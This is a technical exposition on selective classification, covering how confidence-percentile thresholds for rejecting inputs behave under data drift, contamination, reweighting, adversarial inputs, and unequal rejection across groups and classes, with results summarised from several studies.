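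In the tests, more than 90% of the stored inputs were familiar when contamination was rare and came in bursts. AUROC fell by 16 percentage points on average in these streams, and by 11 points in a repeat with new random seeds. Judging each addition against a fixed reference set kept the familiar share to about 11% in the main tests. But even then the additions didn't improve detection, so an operator could leave the reference data unchanged without making detection worse.

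### Harmless drift can look like contamination

Suppose 10,000 photos arrive and 975 of them score above α95, instead of the expected 500. There are at least two possible explanations:

- All the photos show known species, and harmless changes have pushed more of them above the threshold.
- 9,500 photos are like the validation data, and 475 of these score above the threshold as usual. The other 500 show unknown species, with scores distributed like those of the 475.

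The operator should raise the threshold in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. But the scores have the same distribution in both cases, so a rule that doesn't use labels must set the same threshold for both.

If the rule may reject at most 5% of familiar photos, it can reject only 500 of the 975 high-scoring photos in the first case. It also rejects 500 in the second case. Known and unknown species are mixed evenly at every score above the threshold, so it rejects at most 500/975, or 51%, of the unknown ones. With labels, the operator could keep the old threshold and reject all the unknown ones.

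Balachandran proves the general limit. If a rule must keep the rejection rate for familiar inputs at or below a despite possible drift, then in the matching contaminated case it can catch at most

a / [π + a(1 − π)]

of the contaminating inputs. For a = 5%, the limit is 84% when contamination makes up 1% of the inputs, 51% when it makes up 5%, and 34% when it makes up 10%.

This is a worst case, in which the contaminating inputs score the same as the highest-scoring familiar inputs. If photos of very unusual objects all scored far above any familiar photo, a rule could do better. But the operator would have to assume this separation, because they could not confirm it from the scores alone.

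In many systems, people already label the rejected inputs, and those labels can settle the question. For example, a biologist who checks the 975 rejected photos will see whether about half show unknown species.

### Reweighting the validation data

Labeled validation data can also help to estimate accuracy in a new source. Under covariate shift, the operator gives each validation input the weight

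w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is the density ratio, or how common inputs like x are in the new source compared with the old one. The weighted share of right answers among accepted validation inputs then estimates accuracy inside the region for the new source. Reweighting can also give a new percentile, but the unlabeled new inputs needed to estimate the ratios already provide that directly. Its main advantage is that it makes use of the old labels.

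In the earlier example of clear and dim photos, suppose that 900 of 1,000 accepted validation photos are clear and 100 are dim, and that these proportions are reversed at the new site. Weighting each clear photo by 1/9 and each dim photo by 9 gives an estimate of 81.9%, which matches the true accuracy at the new site.

The estimate relies heavily on the 100 dim photos. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 123 here instead of 1,000. If the validation set had no dim photos, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

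Reweighting also needs accurate ratios. Priye and colleagues tested it on the assistant requests, 30% of which were out of scope. The labeled sample already contained out-of-scope requests, so only the mix of categories changed, and the ratios depended only on how common each category was. With the exact ratios, accuracy on accepted requests rose from 75.3% to 93.5%, at a coverage of 45.5%. With estimated ratios, accuracy was 86.7%, below the 90% target, at a coverage of 68.7%.

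Estimation can also fail without warning. Leong trained a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones by their features and used its odds as density ratios, limited to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four safety classifiers, the regression separated the two groups perfectly, so every old prompt got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which an operator could mistake for a good result.

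Leong's system returned sets of candidate labels meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. The features had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and there were only a few hundred prompts, so it was easy to separate the calibration prompts perfectly from the new ones. For the Llama Guard classifier, reducing the features to 32 dimensions raised the share of sets containing the true label from 55.5% to 88.5% on one type of shift. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift, and the improvement may not carry over to other cases.

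### Certify or refuse

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses reweighting to set a threshold for a new source, with labeled data from the old source and unlabeled data from the new one. The method either returns a threshold guaranteed to meet both an error limit and a minimum coverage in the new source, or returns no threshold.

Write L for the classifier's error on an input, 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and ε for the error limit. Under covariate shift, selective risk in the new source is at most ε exactly when

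E_old[w(X)·(L − ε)·1{s(X) ≤ α}] ≤ 0.

The method calculates an upper confidence bound for this average and requires the bound to be low enough to allow for errors in the estimated weights. Coverage can be measured directly on the unlabeled new inputs, without weights.

The guarantee assumes that the weights have a known upper limit and are constant within each of a fixed number of groups of inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that the upper limit alone is not enough. With only that assumption, for any amount of data, there are cases where a suitable threshold exists but every valid method refuses at least half the time.

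Even with the stronger assumption, the method was very conservative. In 1,024 synthetic settings, a version given the exact weights issued certificates in 583, and a version with estimated weights issued them in 8. Neither issued a false certificate. In one setting, the version with estimated weights needed 64 times as much data to succeed every time.

Liu and colleagues also tested two language models on question answering, with SQuAD as the old source and NewsQA as the new one. They required at most 10% wrong answers and at least 60% coverage. The method refused to issue a certificate in all 2,000 trials. Judging by labels examined afterwards, the two models could have answered only about 5% and 21% of the questions within the error limit, so it was right to refuse. A simpler method that did not allow for estimation error almost always certified the weaker model, whose actual error rate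 was 28%.

### Collecting new labels

Of these repairs, only collecting new labels can deal with a change in which answers are correct. Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning some correct high-confidence answers into errors without altering the requests. At a severity of 5%, choosing a new threshold from fresh labels gave 91.3% accuracy on accepted requests, but coverage fell to 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed the test for 90% accuracy, because a stricter threshold does little to remove errors that are among the highest-confidence answers.

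Small changes take many labels to detect. Suppose accuracy inside the region falls from 90% to 87.5%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 950 labeled accepted inputs for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If staff label a random 5% of accepted inputs, the system will have accepted about 19,000 by then. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that also labeled 5% of traffic. It detected a change of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

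With labels on a random sample of accepted inputs, the operator can apply the binomial certificates described earlier to the new source, as long as the source doesn't change again. Labels on rejected inputs, which many systems collect anyway, can't replace this sample because they contain no information about accuracy inside the region.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The 95th-percentile rule applies to inputs drawn at random from the familiar source, not to inputs chosen by an adversary. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of accepted familiar inputs, the region already contains misclassified inputs, and an adversary who submits only those can make every accepted answer wrong. Moving the threshold to another percentile doesn't solve this, because any percentile limits only the share of familiar inputs rejected.

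An automatic reset also lets an adversary raise the threshold by adding many high-scoring inputs to the sample. With a fixed reference set, other people's inputs keep the same scores and the same chance of acceptance. When Balachandran tested contaminating inputs that imitated high-scoring familiar ones, the rejection rate for familiar inputs didn't change, but the system caught fewer of the contaminating inputs.

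### What learning theory can guarantee

In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a framework for learning with abstention under arbitrary shift. The learner receives labeled training data and unlabeled inputs from a new source. It must make few errors on the new inputs it accepts and rarely reject inputs from the training source. It doesn't have to accept many new inputs, and may reject all of them if they are too different from the training data.

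The method compares classifiers that fit the training labels equally well. Suppose one recognizes coyotes by their ears and another by the brown hillside behind them, and both are right on every training photo. If they disagree on photos from a new site, the training labels can't settle which is right, so the system should reject those photos. If the correct rule is among the classifiers that fit the training data, and they all agree on a photo, their answer is right even if the photo looks unfamiliar.

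*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends this idea to sequences of decisions, such as those of a self-driving car. The learner sees an expert's actions in the training environment, but in the new environment it sees only the situations the expert encounters. It follows one policy that fits the training data and stops as soon as any validator disagrees with that policy. The validators are a small group of other policies that also fit the training data.

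Few validators are needed. If the expert's policy and K validators are drawn at random from the same pool, then by symmetry the chance that the expert is the first to disagree with the learner is at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% with 19 validators. By a game-theoretic argument, the same bound holds for any expert policy in the pool if the learner draws the validators at random from a suitable distribution. With n recorded sequences from each environment, the stopping rate in training and the extra loss before stopping in the new environment both shrink roughly in proportion to √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of possible policies.

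α95 meets only the first of the two conditions, since it rejects about 5% of familiar inputs but doesn't limit errors on new ones. To limit those errors under any shift, the theory needs unlabeled data from the new source and a correct rule that belongs to a known class and stays the same in both sources. Goel and colleagues also analyze experts who behave differently in the two environments, and their guarantees weaken as the difference grows.

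## Which classes and groups are rejected

The 95th-percentile rule limits the share of all familiar inputs that the system rejects, but sets no limit for any particular group. Suppose 10,000 validation photos include 400 taken at night, and the night photos tend to have higher incompetence scores:

| | Photos | Accepted | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,600 | 9,340 | 260 | 2.7% |
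| Night | 400 | 160 | 240 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

Overall coverage is exactly 95%, but a biologist who studies nocturnal animals would have to label most photos of them by hand. The rule can reject a larger fraction of smaller groups, up to 0.05/π of a group that makes up a share π of the validation data. It can therefore reject up to a quarter of a group that makes up 20% of the data, and all of a group that makes up 5% or less.

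Unequal rejection is not always a fault. Chow's rule rejects inputs by their chance of error, so it rejects more from a group that is harder to classify. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studies models that predict students' answers, with thresholds that reject 20% of predictions. Rejection rates were 19–22% for every gender category, but rose from 15–18% in school years 5–8 to 22–29% in years 9–11. The paper found no group rejected more than its difficulty would explain, so it does not treat this difference as unfair. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities, because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. A group can be hard to classify simply because the training data contain few examples of it.

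### When rejection makes a group's accuracy worse

Rejection can also lower accuracy on the inputs the system accepts from a group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, looked for this effect on five datasets where a misleading cue usually accompanies the correct label. They treated each combination of label and cue, such as waterbirds photographed on land, as a group. They raised the confidence threshold and tracked accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy before any rejection.

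| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst-group accuracy as rejection increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color in portraits | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on X-rays | Support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | Negation words | Rose slowly |

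Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. Such gaps matter in the X-ray dataset because patients who have fluid around the lung but no chest tube may still be untreated, and a classifier that relies on the tube will tend to miss them.

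Jones and colleagues explain the results with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. (This differs from the logit margin described earlier, which does not depend on the correct label.) A threshold τ rejects every answer with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(m) is the share of a group's answers with a margin of m or less, accuracy on the accepted answers is

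[1 − F(τ)] / [F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)].

Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages:

| Average margin | Accuracy at τ = 0 | Accuracy (coverage) at τ = 0.1 | Accuracy (coverage) at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 85.7% (95%) | 95.6% (52%) |
| 0.3 | 61.8% | 62.7% (92%) | 71.4% (34%) |
| −0.3 | 38.2% | 37.3% (92%) | 28.6% (34%) |

In the last group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so a stricter threshold raises the error rate among the answers that remain. The effect is small near 95% coverage, where the threshold rejects few answers from any group.

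Jones and colleagues proved that accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more, and falls steadily otherwise. The result holds for any symmetric margin distribution whose cumulative curve has a concave logarithm up to its mean. The theorem fits CelebA, where worst-group accuracy started below 50%. It doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where worst-group accuracy started above 50% but the margins were skewed toward confident errors.

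They also compared each classifier with a reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, ignoring groups. The classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. To match the reference at every threshold, a classifier needs to give enough low-confidence answers in the worst group. For example, if that group's error rate is 30% and the other groups' is 5%, the density of answers near zero confidence must be at least six times as high in the worst group. The first rejections would then be at least six times as frequent in that group, so keeping its accuracy from falling behind can require lower coverage for that group.

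Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. These networks had similar accuracy across groups before rejection, and worst-group accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell. Small gaps to the reference remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO also made the groups' margin distributions more similar, which matters because the effect of rejection depends on the whole distribution, not only on accuracy before rejection. The method requires group labels for the training data.

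*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) found a similar effect in models that predict a number. As coverage fell, predictions improved for women, who were the majority in the data, and got worse for men.

### The choice of score changes who is rejected

Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage to later work. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured it in CLIP and similar models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. They set one threshold per score on unlabeled validation images, without using group labels. The table shows their Waterbirds results at a 90% coverage target.

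| Model | Score | Coverage, all images | Coverage, least accepted group | Error rate, all accepted images | Error rate, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Logit margin | 90.9% | 84.1% | 12.6% | 30.6% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Maximum logit | 90.3% | 88.5% | 13.9% | 27.6% |
| LAION CLIP | Logit margin | 90.4% | 77.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| LAION CLIP | Maximum logit | 92.4% | 90.3% | 11.4% | 29.5% |
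| SigLIP | Logit margin | 90.0% | 78.8% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| SigLIP | Maximum logit | 91.4% | 87.2% | 4.2% | 9.5% |

With two classes, maximum softmax ranks images in the same order as the logit margin, so it has the same gaps in coverage between groups. Maximum logit covered the groups more evenly, but more of its accepted answers were wrong.

The logit margin seems to depend on whether the bird and its background match. When Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds, switching between land and water changed the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. Pasting artifacts may account for part of this.

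They also derived how far a group's coverage falls behind. Let π be the group's share of the data, and A the chance that a random member gets a higher confidence score than a random non-member. Averaged over all levels of overall coverage, the group's shortfall is

(1 − π)(½ − A).

In Waterbirds, half the test images have a mismatched background. With the logit margin, A was between 0.25 and 0.31 for these images, so their coverage averaged 9.5 to 12.5 percentage points below overall coverage. The formula gives only an average, so it can't be used to predict the gap at α95.

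Rejecting inputs at random also equalizes coverage, but it doesn't improve accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared each score with a logit margin mixed with random noise. At a target of 80%, maximum logit beat the noisy margins on Waterbirds. But on NICO++, which has 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass and dim light, maximum logit raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For OpenAI CLIP, one of the noisy margins did at least as well as maximum logit on both coverage and errors. A score that treats groups more evenly on one dataset may therefore not do so on another.

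### Why rare classes are rejected more often

Suppose 5% of photos show bobcats and the rest show coyotes. A photo whose features are 19 times as common among bobcats as among coyotes still has only a 50% chance of showing a bobcat, so even an ideal classifier would be least confident about it. A photo that fits both species equally well has a 95% chance of showing a coyote, and the system accepts it.

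Pugnana and colleagues measured this effect on seven two-class datasets in which the minority class made up at most a quarter of the data. They divided the minority class's share of accepted inputs by its share of all inputs, so a ratio of 1 means no change. At 70% coverage, the ratio was below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods. The table shows the two worst and two best methods. The rejection rates are estimates from the average ratios, assuming each method met its coverage target.

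| Method | Ratio at 99% coverage | Minority inputs rejected | Ratio at 70% coverage | Minority inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 0.95 | 6% | 0.38 | 74% |
| DG, which adds an "abstain" class | 0.97 | 4% | 0.41 | 71% |
| AUCross | 1.00 | 1% | 1.00 | 30% |
| PlugInAUC | 1.01 | 0% | 1.05 | 27% |

The ratio fell as coverage fell for all but the last two methods, so values at 95% coverage lie between those in the table. If the minority class makes up 20% of the data, the ratio at 95% coverage can't fall below 0.79, even if every rejected input belongs to that class. A ratio close to 1 can still occur when rejection rates are very unequal. At 99% coverage, SelectiveNet rejected about 6% of minority inputs, six times the overall rate.

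AUCross and PlugInAUC reject inputs whose minority-class score lies between two bounds, rather than rejecting the least confident answers. The bounds are chosen so that rejection doesn't worsen the ranking of minority inputs above majority ones, and the band between them doesn't have to be centered on 50%. But PlugInAUC had a significantly higher error rate than the best methods at one or more coverage levels.

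Unequal rejection can also influence the people who handle the rejected cases. Pugnana and colleagues give the example of a bank whose system abstains more often on bad loan applicants. The bank's staff may come to treat an abstention as evidence against the applicant.

### A separate percentile for each group or class

If the operator knows the group of each new input, a separate threshold for each group can equalize coverage. A camera's clock shows whether a photo was taken at night, so the system could accept 95% of both day and night photos. In the opening example, it would then accept 220 more night photos and 220 fewer day photos. If the classifier is wrong on half of the added night photos and a tenth of the dropped day photos, the change adds 88 errors at the same overall coverage.

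The true class of a new input is unknown, so a per-class threshold has to use the predicted class. The threshold α_j is the chosen percentile of the scores of validation inputs that the classifier labels j. The system accepts an input x with score s(x) and predicted class f(x) when s(x) ≤ α_f(x).

*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to microscope slides of mouse liver. Its network labels each pixel as healthy tissue, one of eight known lesions, or an area without tissue. Pixels with a high Mahalanobis distance from their predicted class count as unknown. Two categories, dying cells and staining or processing artifacts, were absent from training and served as unknown anomalies.

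| Outcome | One global threshold | One threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue rejected as unknown | 0.07% | 0.09% |
| Known lesions rejected as unknown | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| Unknown anomalies accepted as known lesions | 0.69% | 10.51% |
| Unknown anomalies accepted as healthy | 0.30% | 0.11% |

About three-quarters of the labeled pixels in the training and validation data were healthy, so healthy tissue largely determined the global percentile. Lesions had very different scores, and a threshold that suited healthy tissue rejected many of them. The smallest lesion class made up 0.1% of the pixels, so rejecting all of it would barely affect overall coverage.

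Graf and colleagues chose the percentile for each rule separately, settling on the 98.6th for the global threshold and the 99.6th for the per-class thresholds. Part of the drop in rejected lesions therefore comes from the looser percentile used for the per-class thresholds.

With per-class thresholds, the system accepted many more unknown anomalies as known lesions. The classifier assigns every unknown input to a known class, and the system accepts the input if that class has a lenient threshold. The size of the increase is uncertain because the test set had only 78 annotated regions of unknown anomalies. If the two kinds of error are equally serious, the per-class rule is better unless unknown anomalies are about 2.5 times as common as known lesions. Graf and colleagues expect known lesions to be more common in practice. A pathologist would also still see an unknown anomaly labeled as a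 known lesion, but might miss one labeled healthy.

Splitting the validation data leaves fewer examples for each threshold, which makes the percentiles less precise. In the liver data, the number of annotated validation regions ranged from 55 for fibrosis to 492 for microsteatosis, a type of fat accumulation. Pixels from the same region are similar, so the millions of pixels amount to fewer independent examples. Graf and colleagues added the training data when computing percentiles, which provides more examples but can make the thresholds too strict for new tissue.

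Because the rule uses the predicted class, it also does not guarantee 95% coverage for each true class. Suppose the classifier labels 60 of 100 bobcats correctly and labels the other 40 as coyotes. If the bobcat threshold accepts 57 of the 60 and the coyote threshold accepts 10 of the 40, coverage of real bobcats is 67%, and 10 of the 67 accepted labels are wrong.

Labeled data make it possible to control errors by true class instead. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) learns two overlapping regions for a two-class problem, one for each class. Each region may miss at most a chosen share of its class. The method abstains in the overlap, which it makes as small as possible. With many classes or groups, certifying a separate error limit for each takes far more labels.

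### The worst class in a new domain

Per-class thresholds may also fail to carry over to a new domain. The clearest evidence comes from prediction sets, where "coverage" means how often the set of candidate labels contains the true one. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They used ImageNet photos to set thresholds meant to include the true label 90% of the time, then applied them to sketches of the same 1,000 classes.

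The sets contained the true label for about 86% of the sketches overall, but less than 70% of the time for 10–12% of classes, and never for the worst class. With 50 sketches per class, chance would put almost no class that low if the true rate were 90%. The system returned a set for every sketch, so it did not reject these classes, even though the sets for some of them were nearly always wrong.

On new ImageNet photos, separate thresholds for each class raised the worst class from about 20% to 52–55%, but on sketches the worst class stayed at zero. The thresholds that classes needed on sketches correlated only weakly with those computed from photos (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.20). Accuracy on photos also predicted poorly which classes would fail, although accuracy on sketches predicted this well. Larger models were more accurate, but the share of classes below 70% stayed at 10–13%.

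Labels from the new domain helped, but many were needed. With 15 labeled sketches per class (15,000 in total), the prediction sets for the worst class contained the true label 50–55% of the time. With five or fewer per class, the method could guarantee its target only by returning all 1,000 labels for every sketch.

Sharma and Dutta also tested a rejection rule that needs no new labels. The system accepts a sketch only if its set contains at most five labels. It accepted 47% of sketches with CLIP and 74% with SigLIP, and the sets for accepted sketches contained the true label 88% and 90% of the time, respectively. The rule improves the average by rejecting many sketches from the hardest classes, and someone would then have to label those sketches by hand.
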